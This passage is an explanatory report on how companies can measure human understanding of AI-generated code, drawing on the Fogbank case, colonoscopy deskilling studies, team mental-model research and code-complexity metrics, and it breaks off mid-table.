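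The loan experiment shows why the scales have to match. If we stretch the seven-point scale to run from 0 to 100, the moderated group's rating of 4.60 becomes 60%. They got 36% of the questions right, which suggests 24 points of overconfidence. Correcting for guessing lowers their score to 16% and widens the gap to 44 points. Neither gap is a meaningful measure of overconfidence, because a rating of 7 stood for understanding how facts about a borrower interact, not for getting every question right.

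Even a biased survey can track change if the bias stays the same, because

change in self-rating = change in understanding + change in overconfidence.

If a team's average score falls from 6 to 5 and its expected score from 8 to 7, a survey alone would catch the decline. But if the score falls from 6 to 4 while people still expect 8, the survey shows no change even though overconfidence has doubled. This could easily happen when a team starts using a new agent. A survey is safer when the same people answer the same questions each time and have nothing to gain from a high rating. It also shouldn't follow an explanation exercise, which could lower everyone's ratings. The company would still need to test a random sample of the team occasionally to check whether the bias has changed.

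### Rules that require contributors to explain their code

Open-source projects face this problem with strangers, who can use AI to produce a large change in minutes that volunteers then have to check. In early 2026, LLVM, which maintains widely used compiler tools, adopted a policy that allows AI tools but makes contributors responsible for the result. Contributors have to read and review what the tool wrote before asking anyone else to, and should be able to answer questions about it during review.

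The policy sets no test or pass mark, so a reviewer finds out whether a contributor understands the change only by asking. Reviewers usually ask in writing, and a contributor can paste the question into the tool that wrote the code. A good written reply is therefore weak evidence that the contributor understands the change, although it may still help the reviewer.

A project that wanted to check compliance could pick one in twenty AI-assisted changes at random and hold a ten-minute call about each. Someone who submitted 20 changes without understanding them would have a 64% chance of getting at least one call (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). The calls would take time that volunteers may not have, and contributors could avoid them by not disclosing their AI use. Sampling from all changes would remove the incentive to hide AI use, but more of the calls would go to people who wrote their code by hand.

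## Rebuilding or repairing a system without AI help

A reconstitution drill is an exercise in which people rebuild or repair a system without its usual experts or tools. It can test more than a ten-minute call, in which even a contributor who does well answers only the questions the reviewer thought of. If Ben had to rewrite `decode.py` without the old file or an agent, he would have to settle every detail, including some that none of his colleagues has noticed.

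People can fail such a drill for reasons a quiz doesn't reveal. The documents may be missing or wrong, or the engineers may depend on a tool they no longer have. The students who extended their websites without the agent still had the code, which people doing a rebuild don't have. The system may also have depended on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and never put into words, equations or diagrams. An examiner can't write a question about knowledge that the staff can't state and the documents don't contain.

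### A material that nobody could make any more

One well-documented case involves Fogbank, a classified material in the W76, an American submarine-launched warhead. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 in 2000 and needed more of the material. NNSA had kept few records of how workers made Fogbank in the 1980s, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left, and the only production facility that remained was a small pilot plant.

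NNSA noticed this at the start and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, and meanwhile to experiment in the pilot plant and develop a substitute. The new plant started about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. NNSA ran short of money for the pilot plant after 2003 and did less work there than planned. It gave up on the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again, although its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

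In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million for the production problems, $23 million for the substitute and $24 million for keeping an assembly plant ready while it waited. Some accounts give a total of $92 million because they count the $23 million twice.

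Scientists at Los Alamos, one of the weapons laboratories, later published an explanation. The original process had left an impurity in the material, and a later production step depended on the impurity, although nobody had documented or tested for this. The new process removed too much of it. Once the team understood this, they added the impurity deliberately and monitored the amount.

The workers of the 1980s could therefore make Fogbank without fully knowing why their process worked. Complete records of what they knew would not have explained the role of the impurity. They would also have passed any quiz on the process, because nobody knew enough to ask about the impurity. The new team learned about its role only because their first attempts failed.

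The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the GAO report shows bad management, and disputed a newspaper's reading of the delay as a sign of fading expertise. GAO puts most of the blame on management, and notes that the delay in opening the new plant was almost exactly as long as the delay to the programme. But it also says that NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make the material. NNSA would have had to relearn the process even under better managers, though they might have left enough time for it.

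### What an archive can preserve

In the 1990s, sociologists of science argued from the historical record and designers' recollections that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. They claimed that if design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, anyone who started again would partly have to reinvent the weapons rather than copy them. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that scientists at the weapons laboratories were recording their know-how in a secret archive because they feared that the country might otherwise be unable to maintain its stockpile in 10 or 20 years.

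An archive can preserve only what people can describe and think worth describing. It also can't establish how much to trust a weapon that no one is allowed to test. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), a paper from Sandia, another of the laboratories, describes an often heated debate among weapons scientists about how best to maintain confidence in the stockpile when design and testing are restricted.

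The Fogbank case supports a moderate version of the sociologists' argument. People lost the knowledge of how to make the material and later recovered it. Successful production began in spring 2008, according to NNSA, whose account the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation repeats. But the team had a pilot plant, money for a new factory and a way to tell good batches from bad ones. A team with no reliable test might have made unusable material without knowing it.

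Fogbank's makers took their knowledge with them when they left, whereas a team may never have known how a file written by an agent works. The company would need to compare a drill's result with an earlier one to tell whether the team has lost this knowledge or never had it.

### Exercises with the usual tools switched off

Software companies run disaster-recovery exercises, in which engineers pretend that a server or a whole data centre has failed, restore the service and record how long it took. These exercises can reveal a backup that doesn't work or instructions that leave out a step. But engineers can often pass without understanding what went wrong, by going back to an earlier version as Chen did with `dedup.py`. To test repair, an examiner has to prevent this, for example by planting the fault in every stored version.

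Airline pilots practise flying by hand, and examiners check them in simulators with some of the automation switched off. The score depends in large part on how closely the pilot keeps to the required height, speed and course. This is a good test of a skill that fades without practice, but a pilot could fly accurately by hand without understanding why the autopilot had disconnected, or could understand the autopilot very well but be out of practice at flying.

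### Doctors who had become used to AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and some clinics now use AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly use such a system perform when it is off. The study used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the same doctors worked with the system on some dates and without it on others.

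The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. Their main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

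The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06.

The study was observational, based on past records, and had no comparison group of doctors who went without AI throughout, so the researchers can't rule out that other changes during those months affected the results. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience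 could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no figures for how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. She also suspects that the two groups of patients differed in ways the statistics didn't capture. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause and treats the finding as an early signal.

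The figures for examinations with AI make the result harder to interpret. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it, so AI appears to have helped. But both rates are below the 28.4% they achieved before AI was introduced. AI may have made up for only part of a loss of skill, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. A company could have the same problem if it judged a coding agent by switching it off for a week. If its engineers had become worse at working alone, the agent would look more useful than it had been when they started using it.

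In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth) of at least 5 millimetres. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
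|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. The apparent rise among inexperienced doctors is misleading, because three with lower rates did very few examinations in the last period. After the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before AI (odds ratio 1.03).

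For experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). At the lower end, their rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't exclude a drop almost as large as the Polish one. Still, it weakens the case that the Polish result reflects a general effect of using AI. The two studies also used different AI systems and measures, which may partly explain why their results differ.

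Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) discuss the Polish study in a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that doctors who practise one task less may put the effort into another, such as inspecting the bowel more completely. In their view, this shift is harmful only if doctors lose abilities they need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off.

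In a reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say they meant their study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question. They compare the result to aviation, where heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. In both cases, the loss of skill may have little to do with understanding. For example, a doctor who overlooks an adenoma would probably recognise it if a colleague pointed it out.

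### A drill for one file

Suppose the company wants to know whether Ben could rebuild `decode.py`, the file that repairs garbled characters. An examiner sets up a copy of the pipeline, deletes the file and its version history, and gives Ben the documentation, the other nine files and some raw pages. Ben may use an editor and Python's reference manual, but not AI or web search, since search engines often show AI answers. The examiner keeps the old file and answers Ben's questions, but each answer counts as a hint.

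| Score | How the examiner measures it | Ben's result |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Run the whole pipeline on 1,000 pages with the old file, then with the new one | Repairs all the characters, but leaves in 50 pages that the old pipeline removed |
| Time against a baseline | Divide his time by the time he takes to write a similar file from complete instructions | 5 hours / 2 hours = 2.5 |
| Outside hints | Count the examiner's answers and note how much each gave away | 3 |
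| Gaps in the records | List the facts he needed that the documents omitted or got wrong | 4 |

Ben's file does everything the documentation specifies, and he would have passed if the examiner had tested only that file. But with the new file in place, `dedup.py` removes 40 of the 1,000 pages instead of 90. The old `decode.py` also turned double spaces into single ones, which nobody had documented. `dedup.py` treats an extra space as an extra word, so it now misses copies of a page whose spacing differs. As with Fogbank's impurity, a later step depended on a side effect of an earlier one, and people noticed only when a cleaner version removed it. The company can now document the spacing rule and write a test for it, which may be more useful than Ben's score.

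A difference between the old and new output may come from a fault in the old file rather than a mistake by Ben. Colleagues should judge a sample of the differences without knowing which version produced which output. The examiner should also set a time limit and record an unfinished rebuild as unfinished.

Hints and time need to be reported together, since a person who asks for help early will usually finish sooner. Hints also differ in how much they give away. Telling Ben which document to read gives away much less than telling him that the old file changed the spacing.

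### Lost skill and lost understanding

The baseline helps separate people who can't write code without an agent from people who don't know what the code has to do. Suppose Chen does the same drill without having talked to Ben about it.

| Engineer | Similar file from complete instructions | Rebuild of `decode.py` | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 2 hours | 5 hours | 2.5 |
| Chen | 6 hours | 7 hours | 1.2 |

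Ben did better than Chen on the rebuild itself, but he spent three hours more on it than on the similar file, while Chen spent only one hour more. Chen is slow at both tasks, perhaps because he rarely writes code by hand, so he needs practice. Ben writes code quickly but had to work out what the file was for, so he would gain more from better documentation or from studying the pipeline.

This comparison depends on the two tasks being about equally hard. The company can check this by giving both to engineers from another team, with complete instructions for each. It should also vary which task people do first. With only two or three engineers, one person's bad morning could still change the ratios a lot, so the examiner should look at how the engineers spent their time before drawing conclusions.

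### Reproducing a result that AI produced

A company can run a similar drill on research. Suppose an agent reports that removing near-copies from the training data raised a model's test score by 2 points. In a reproduction drill, Ana gets the written report without the script, designs her own version of the experiment, and trains models with and without the near-copies. She doesn't get the script because rerunning it would show whether the same program gives the same figure, which a person can check without understanding the experiment.

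She won't get exactly the same figure, because training involves chance. If the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, and she trains n models of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

√(2/n) points.

With one model of each kind, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so a difference of 0.5 points wouldn't contradict the agent's result. With eight of each, the standard error is 0.5 points, and a difference of 0.5 would be hard to reconcile with the reported 2-point difference unless the agent's figure came from very few runs. Ana and the examiner should agree on the number of runs and what counts as a match before she starts, so that she can't keep training models until the answer looks right.

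If the results don't match, Ana may have made a mistake, the report may leave something out, or the agent's claim may be wrong. She can then open the script and look for the first point where the two experiments differ. She might find, for example, that the agent had also removed very short pages without mentioning it. If the results do match, the report is probably complete enough to follow, but Ana may still not know why removing copies helps. The examiner could ask her to predict the result of using a different threshold and then run that experiment too.

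### Cost and rarity

If each rebuild takes an engineer one day and the examiner another day, a drill on all ten files would use 20 working days, without counting the baseline tasks. The company would probably test only a few files. Suppose its engineers could rebuild seven of the ten. A drill on one file chosen at random would miss the problem 70% of the time. With three files, the chance of missing it falls to

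7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 ≈ 0.29.

Ben now knows how `decode.py` works, which is good for the company, but repeating the drill on that file would show less about how his understanding changes over time. Using a different file each time avoids this problem, but some files are harder to rebuild than others, which is another reason to compare each rebuild with a baseline.

Companies rarely lose a whole file and its history, and if one agent becomes unavailable they can often use another. Regular rebuilds of something as easy to replace as `length.py` would therefore be hard to justify. They are easier to justify when the company couldn't replace a component quickly or has reason to distrust the agent that wrote it. A drill also takes less work while someone like Ana, who wrote the original instructions, is still there to fill the gaps it exposes.

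## Measuring what a team understands together

A rebuild drill tests one engineer at a time, but whether a company can maintain a system depends on what its engineers know collectively. Nobody can know all of a large system. At 200 lines an hour, an engineer would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, to read a million lines of code once, and colleagues would have changed much of the code by then. Storey cites a 1988 field study in which Curtis and colleagues observed that no developer understood a whole system. She thinks a team needs only enough shared understanding to change the system safely.

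A team's shared understanding of a system can mean overlap, where several people know the same part, or coverage, where every part has at least one person who knows it. Suppose three engineers work on a system of ten files. If all three know only `fetch.py`, they have overlap but cover just one file. If they divide the files among themselves, they cover all ten, but when one of them leaves, nobody on the team knows that person's files.

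### A coverage matrix

Suppose the examiner gave Ana, Ben and Chen an unaided test on every file before Ben and Chen rebuilt `decode.py`.

| File | Ana | Ben | Chen | People who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `fetch.py` | Pass | – | – | 1 |
| 2. `decode.py` | Pass | – | – | 1 |
| 3. `language.py` | Pass | Pass | – | 2 |
| 4. `length.py` | – | – | Pass | 1 |
| 5. `blocklist.py` | – | – | – | 0 |
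| 6. `privacy.py` | – | – | – | 0 |
| 7. `quality.py` | – | – | – | 0 |
| 8. `dedup.py` | – | – | – | 0 |
| 9. `report.py` | – | – | – | 0 |
| 10. `run.py` | – | – | – | 0 |

The team covers four of the ten files, and covers one of them twice. The engineers passed 5 of their 30 tests, or 17%, so their average score understates what they know together. But coverage of 40% makes the team look more secure than it is. If Ana left, it would fall to 20%. (The truck factor, a related figure, estimates the risk of departures from records of who changed what.)

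If Ben and Chen both passed the test on `decode.py` after rebuilding it, three people would know that file, but coverage would still be four out of ten. The company would depend less on Ana but would be no closer to understanding `privacy.py`.

Lucky passes also raise coverage, because one pass is enough to count a file as covered. Suppose people who don't know a file still pass its test 10% of the time. A file that nobody knows then has a 27% chance of being counted as covered with three engineers (1 − 0.9³), and a 65% chance with ten. When only one person passes, the examiner can reduce this error by giving that person a second set of questions.

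A matrix of files also leaves out the connections between them. One engineer could pass a test on `run.py` and another a test on `dedup.py` without either knowing that the sort in one file determines which copies the other keeps. Testing all 45 possible pairs of ten files would take too long, but the examiner can add a row for each connection known to matter.

### Comparing mental models

Psychologists who study teams have mostly measured how much the members' understanding overlaps. In 1990 Cannon-Bowers and Salas proposed that expert teams coordinate with little talk because their members have similar mental models of the task and of one another. Researchers call this overlap a shared mental model.

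To measure a team's shared mental model, researchers first analyse the task and list its main concepts. They then ask each member how these concepts are related. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* describes paired ratings as one of the most common methods. Members fill in a grid, rating every pair of concepts on a scale such as 1 (very unrelated) to 7 (very related). Other researchers have members sort cards or arrange concepts on a map.

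Suppose Ana and Ben each rate all six pairs of four concepts from the pipeline. Both think `run.py` sorts the pages so that the nightly report can list the best ones first. The last column holds the correct ratings, which engineers agreed on after tracing the code.

| Pair | Ana | Ben | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score and sort | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Quality score and duplicate removal | 2 | 2 | 5 |
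| Quality score and report | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Sort and duplicate removal | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Sort and report | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Duplicate removal and report | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Each column has an average of 4. To correlate Ana's ratings with Ben's, we subtract 4 from every rating, multiply the two results for each pair, and add up the products. This gives 4 + 4 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 17. The squares of each person's differences add up to 18, so the correlation is

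r = 17 / √(18 × 18) ≈ 0.94.

The two engineers' models are very similar, but each has a correlation of −9/√(18 × 32), or about −0.38, with the reference. Researchers call this comparison with the reference "accuracy", and both engineers are wrong in the same way.

Many researchers use a program called Pathfinder to turn the raw ratings into a network instead of correlating them. Pathfinder links two concepts directly unless a chain of closer relationships connects them. To compare two people, researchers take each concept, count the neighbours it has in both networks, and divide by the number it has in either. The average over all concepts is the similarity score. *Team mental models and team performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006) used Pathfinder to study similarity and accuracy in 71 real teams.

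Measuring the accuracy of a team's understanding requires a reference to compare it with. This is usually an expert's understanding of the system, but an AI-built system may have no expert. The examiner could then run experiments, for example by changing some quality scores and checking whether `dedup.py` keeps different pages. An agent's own account of the pipeline is a poor reference, since Ana and Ben may have learned their mistake from it.

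### Whether similar models go with better teamwork

*The Influence Of Shared Mental Models On Team Process And Performance* (Mathieu, Goodwin and Heffner, 2000) reports an experiment in which 56 pairs of undergraduates flew missions in a PC flight-combat simulation. To measure their mental models, each student separately rated pairs of concepts about the task and about working as a team. Teams whose members had more similar models worked together better on later missions and performed better. The better teamwork statistically accounted for the entire link between similar models and performance, which fits the idea that similar models help people coordinate.

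*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies of 3,738 teams. It included transactive memory, where team members know different things and the team knows who knows what. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with team performance.

| Measure | Correlation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All measures combined | 0.38 | 0.33 to 0.43 |
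| Shared mental models | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.39 |
| Similarity alone | 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Accuracy alone | 0.34 | 0.26 to 0.42 |
| Transactive memory | 0.44 | 0.37 to 0.51 |

A correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the differences in performance. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus raised the figures to correct for unreliable measurement, and the uncorrected average was 0.33. The correlation was 0.44 when people judged performance and 0.31 when researchers used an objective measure such as a simulation score. Part of the link may therefore come from judges rating a team more highly because its members seem to understand one another.

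For project teams, which include engineering and development teams, the correlation with performance was 0.52 for shared models and 0.54 for transactive memory. Both appear to matter, which suggests that a company shouldn't measure overlap alone. The results don't establish that similar models cause good performance, because working well together can also make people's models more similar.

In a separate analysis of 23 studies, *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (2010), DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that shared models predicted performance whichever method researchers used to measure them. However, shared models predicted how well people worked together only when the method captured how their knowledge was organised. Paired ratings do this, but questionnaires that ask members whether they agree with statements about the task don't.

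### Software teams that did not converge

In *Cognitive divergence and shared mental models in software development project teams*, Levesque, Wilson and Wholey (2001) found that members' models of the group's work and of one another's expertise did not become more similar over time, contrary to their prediction. As roles became more specialised, people interacted less, and their models had less in common.

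This could be bad for a team, or it could simply result from dividing the work. If Ana mostly works on files 1 to 5 and Ben on files 6 to 10, their mental models may become less similar even as the team's coverage rises. A company that tracked only similarity would see only the decline. But Levesque and colleagues also looked at who members thought was expert in what, and a team that divides its work needs to agree on that.

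Other research on software developers gives some support for measuring the overlap between team members' mental models. *Shared Mental Models and Coordination in Large-Scale, Distributed Software Development* (2001), a dissertation based on three field studies at a large telecommunications company, found that shared models helped teams coordinate. Development also took less time when people had previously worked on the same parts of the software. Scozzi, Crowston and colleagues mapped the mental models of some developers of Lucene, an open-source search library. The core developers' models overlapped a great deal, and some of the differences were related to how long people had been on the project.

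### Knowing who knows what

Psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the idea of transactive memory in the 1980s. A later experiment by Liang and colleagues, which Lewis and Herndon (2011) describe, shows why transactive memory might help groups. Members of each group learned to assemble an electronic device, either together or individually. The groups that had trained together remembered more as a group, coordinated better and did better work. The researchers attributed this to members having learned who was good at what.

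Experiments like this take a lot of time, so Lewis (2003) developed a 15-item questionnaire in *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field*. It asks team members whether they have specialised knowledge, trust one another's knowledge and coordinate well. Lewis tested it on 124 laboratory teams, 64 consulting teams of business students and 27 teams from technology companies. The items don't refer to a particular task, so a company could use the same questionnaire for its pipeline team and its sales team.

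The drawback is that people report what they believe, which may be wrong. *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* treats the accuracy of people's beliefs about their colleagues' expertise as something that varies between groups. Suppose Chen thinks Ana is the person who knows the pipeline. He could honestly report that he trusts her knowledge, and the team could score well on the questionnaire even though nobody knows six of the files.

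The examiner can check such beliefs against the coverage matrix. If the examiner asks Chen who could explain each of the ten files without AI, and he names Ana every time, he is right about three. Nobody could explain six of the others, and Chen himself could explain `length.py`. An engineer who knows that nobody understands `privacy.py` can at least allow time to study it before changing it.

### Stopping a simulation to ask questions

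During an incident, a team also has to know what the system is doing at that moment. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how pilots and other operators keep track of events, developed a test of this called the situation awareness global assessment technique. The examiner stops a simulation at an unannounced moment, blanks the screens and asks operators what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The examiner marks their answers against the simulator's records.

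For the pipeline team, the examiner could simulate a nightly run in which `dedup.py` has stopped removing pages. When the run pauses, Ana, Ben and Chen separately say which step is running, whether the page count is normal and what will be wrong with the training set if the run continues. Their answers show how much their understanding overlaps and how much they cover between them. If only Chen notices that the page count is abnormal, he has caught the fault but still has to tell the others.

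Engineers can look at their screens during a real incident, so a test with blank screens may be too strict for facts they could find in seconds. Such a test also measures awareness of the current run more than understanding of the design.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that Sanneman and Shah have used Endsley's technique as the basis for a measure of the quality of AI explanations. It also warns that researchers keep inventing ways to measure people's mental models of AI systems but have not yet established how reliable or valid those measures are.

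### Debt in code, people and documents

Storey's model distinguishes three kinds of debt to explain how a team can lose its shared understanding even when its code is in good condition.

| Debt | Where it lies | What it limits | Example from the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Code | How the system can change | `report.py` repeats the number 0.8 instead of reading it from `dedup.py` |
| Cognitive | People | How the team can reason about changes | Nobody knows that `dedup.py` depends on the sort |
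| Intent | Documents, tests and other records | Whether the system still does what people meant it to do | No record gives the reason for the sort |

Each kind of debt can add to the others. If nobody records the sort's purpose, a new engineer may not learn it and may write a second duplicate remover to fix a problem the sort already solves, which makes the code harder to understand. Storey expects AI to reduce technical debt in many teams while the other two kinds grow.

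She lists several signs of cognitive debt. People avoid changing the system, changes have unexpected results, and newcomers take a long time to become useful. Members also lose track of who knows what, or worry about what will happen if a particular person leaves. These signs are good reasons to look more closely, but most can have other causes. For example, newcomers may be slow because the code is bad. The model also has no formula for the size of a debt, so a company can't use it to compare teams' debts.

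*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) analyses practitioners' reports in 76 sources from February 2025 to September 2026, mostly articles by software engineers. The writers describe code that passes its tests although nobody can explain it, reviews that become shallower as the volume of code grows, and a small group that ends up handling everything that requires deep knowledge. One says that a ten-minute repair can become a four-hour investigation when no one understands the system.

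These accounts show what engineers worry about, not how common the problems are. Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately don't count them, and people who write about AI online may be unusually enthusiastic or sceptical. The study isn't independent support for Storey's model, because she co-wrote the study and many of the accounts respond to one of her blog posts, though the researchers excluded articles that merely restated it.

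One writer recommends a quarterly audit of AI-written files that change often, to check whether two engineers can explain each one. In the matrix above, only `language.py` would pass. Another suggests that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before release, which would ensure that someone understands it at release but not a year later. Others track how long the team takes to recover from failures, or how often it reverses a change. One source acknowledges that its metrics don't measure human understanding directly.

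Tavantzis and colleagues advise companies to report comprehension scores by team and not to use them to judge individuals, who might otherwise hide what they don't know. The examiner would still need individual results to build the matrix, but could give managers only the last column.

### When the whole team asks the same agent

If Chen asks Ana about `decode.py`, she learns that he is working on it and he learns whether she knows the answer, but neither learns anything about the other if he asks an agent instead. Storey lists this reliance on private conversations with AI as a sign that a team is losing its transactive memory. Levesque and colleagues found that team members who interacted less had less similar mental models, which makes the concern plausible, but they studied teams that worked long before coding agents existed.

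An AI system can also change how people communicate with one another. The National Academies describe a 2018 study by McNeese and colleagues in which an AI teammate volunteered less information than human teammates. Over time the humans volunteered less too, and coordination suffered. A current agent might behave differently, and a company could set one up to tell Chen which colleague last worked on a file.

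A common source also makes similarity harder to interpret. Ana and Ben could have reached their correlation of 0.94 by reading the same mistaken summary of the sort. In teams without AI, people who agree have often learned about the system in different ways, so their agreement is some evidence that they are right. If two engineers each have a 20% chance of being wrong about a file, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 4% of the time. If both repeat an agent's answer that has the same chance of being wrong, both will be wrong 20% of the time. An audit that requires two engineers to explain each file is therefore much weaker if both learned the explanation from the agent.

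The examiner can add the agent to the matrix as a fourth column to show how much the team depends on it. If the agent passes all ten tests when it has the code, the team covers ten files with it and four without it, so six depend on it. The examiner needs to retest the agent whenever the company changes the model or the files the agent can read. One of the practitioners also points out that an agent loses what was in its context when a session ends, whereas a departing engineer leaves notes and memories behind. If the reason for the sort appeared only in an earlier session, the agent could pass a test on what `run.py` does and still be unable to say why anyone wanted the pages in that order.

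## Readability and complexity scores computed from code

The examiner needed 30 tests to fill in the coverage matrix for Ana, Ben and Chen, and would have to repeat some of them whenever an agent changed a file. A program can score all ten files in seconds without human subjects, and rescore them after every change. Posnett, Hindle and Devanbu describe the appeal of building readability checks into programmers' tools, but call readability subjective and hard to measure automatically. Many developers already see some of these scores. SonarSource, a company that makes code-checking software, introduced one called cognitive complexity in 2017 and now reports it by default.

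### Two ways to count complexity

Thomas McCabe proposed cyclomatic complexity in 1976. It counts the independent paths through a piece of code. If we draw the code as a graph, with a node for each step and an edge for each possible move from one step to the next, the score is

V = E − N + 2P,

where E is the number of edges, N the number of nodes and P the number of separate functions. For one function whose decisions each have two outcomes, V equals the number of decisions plus one.

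Suppose this is the main function in `dedup.py`:

```python
def remove_copies(pages):
    kept = []
    for page in pages:
        copy = False
        for other in kept:
            if overlap(page, other) >= 0.8:
                copy = True
        if not copy:
            kept.append(page)
    return kept
```

Each of the nine lines below the first is a node, and 12 edges connect them, so V = 12 − 9 + 2 = 5. Counting the two loops and two conditions and adding one also gives 5.

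*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) describes how SonarSource's Cognitive Complexity score differs from cyclomatic complexity. A loop or condition adds 1, plus another 1 for every loop or condition that encloses it. A switch statement, which chooses among several cases, adds 1 however many cases it has, whereas cyclomatic complexity rises with each case.

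| Part of the function | Cyclomatic | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1 | 0 |
| `for page in pages` | 1 | 1 |
| `for other in kept` | 1 | 2 |
| `if overlap(page, other) >= 0.8` | 1 | 3 |
| `if not copy` | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 8 |

The nesting rule reflects the idea that a reader has to keep the outer loops in mind while working out the inner ones. But changing 0.8 to 0.08 would make the function remove far too many pages without changing either total.

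### Learning readability from people's ratings

Researchers can derive a readability score from people's opinions instead of choosing a counting rule themselves. Buse and Weimer (2010), in *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, collected ratings of code snippets from 120 people and looked for simple textual features that correlated with the ratings. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which several developers rate each snippet and researchers combine the ratings into one label, such as "readable" or "unreadable", then train a classifier to predict it. Combining the ratings treats disagreement between developers as noise, although different developers may find different code readable.

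A classifier of this kind gives each feature a weight. Here is an invented one that uses only L, the number of characters in the longest line:

probability of "readable" = 1 / (1 + e^−(2 − 0.04L)).

The longest line in `remove_copies` has 43 characters, including indentation, so the probability is about 57%. Replacing every name with a single letter would shorten the longest line to 30 characters and raise the probability to 69%, although most people would find the function harder to follow. Real classifiers use many more features and may avoid this mistake.

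Buse and Weimer's classifier was about 80% effective at predicting the ratings, better than the average human rater. Its scores also correlated strongly with how often code changed and with reported defects, in over 2.2 million lines of code. But the raters had judged very short snippets, which averaged about ten lines according to *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2025). Buse and Weimer had also deliberately removed most of the difficulty that comes from context or complicated algorithms. The classifier therefore predicts how easy code looks, which may differ from how well people understand it.

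### Scores compared with measured understanding

*Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) compared 121 metrics with how well people understood code. The metrics included cyclomatic complexity, the number of lines, the readability of comments and the developer's experience. Fifty students and 13 professional developers read Java methods from a set of 50, taken from ten open-source projects. They said whether they understood each method they read and answered three questions to check their understanding.

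None of the 121 metrics captured how well people understood the code. Muñoz Barón and colleagues report that only one had a weak correlation with reading time (0.11), and that the strongest correlation with people's ratings was −0.13. Trockman and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that combinations of code features had a small but significant correlation with understanding. Each method had eight or nine readers, so the measurements were noisy and the true correlations may be somewhat stronger.

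The same data show why predicting people's opinions isn't enough. De Silva and colleagues' counts imply that participants claimed to understand the method in 304 of 440 cases, but got at least one of the three questions wrong in 227 of those 304. A classifier that predicted these claims perfectly would often label a method understandable when readers had misunderstood part of it.

Muñoz Barón and colleagues found more encouraging results for cognitive complexity. They combined data from ten earlier experiments, which covered 427 code snippets and about 24,000 human evaluations. If the score measures difficulty, it should correlate positively with time and the combined measure in the table, and negatively with the table's other measures.

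| Measure of understanding | Experiments | Snippets | Average correlation | Range |
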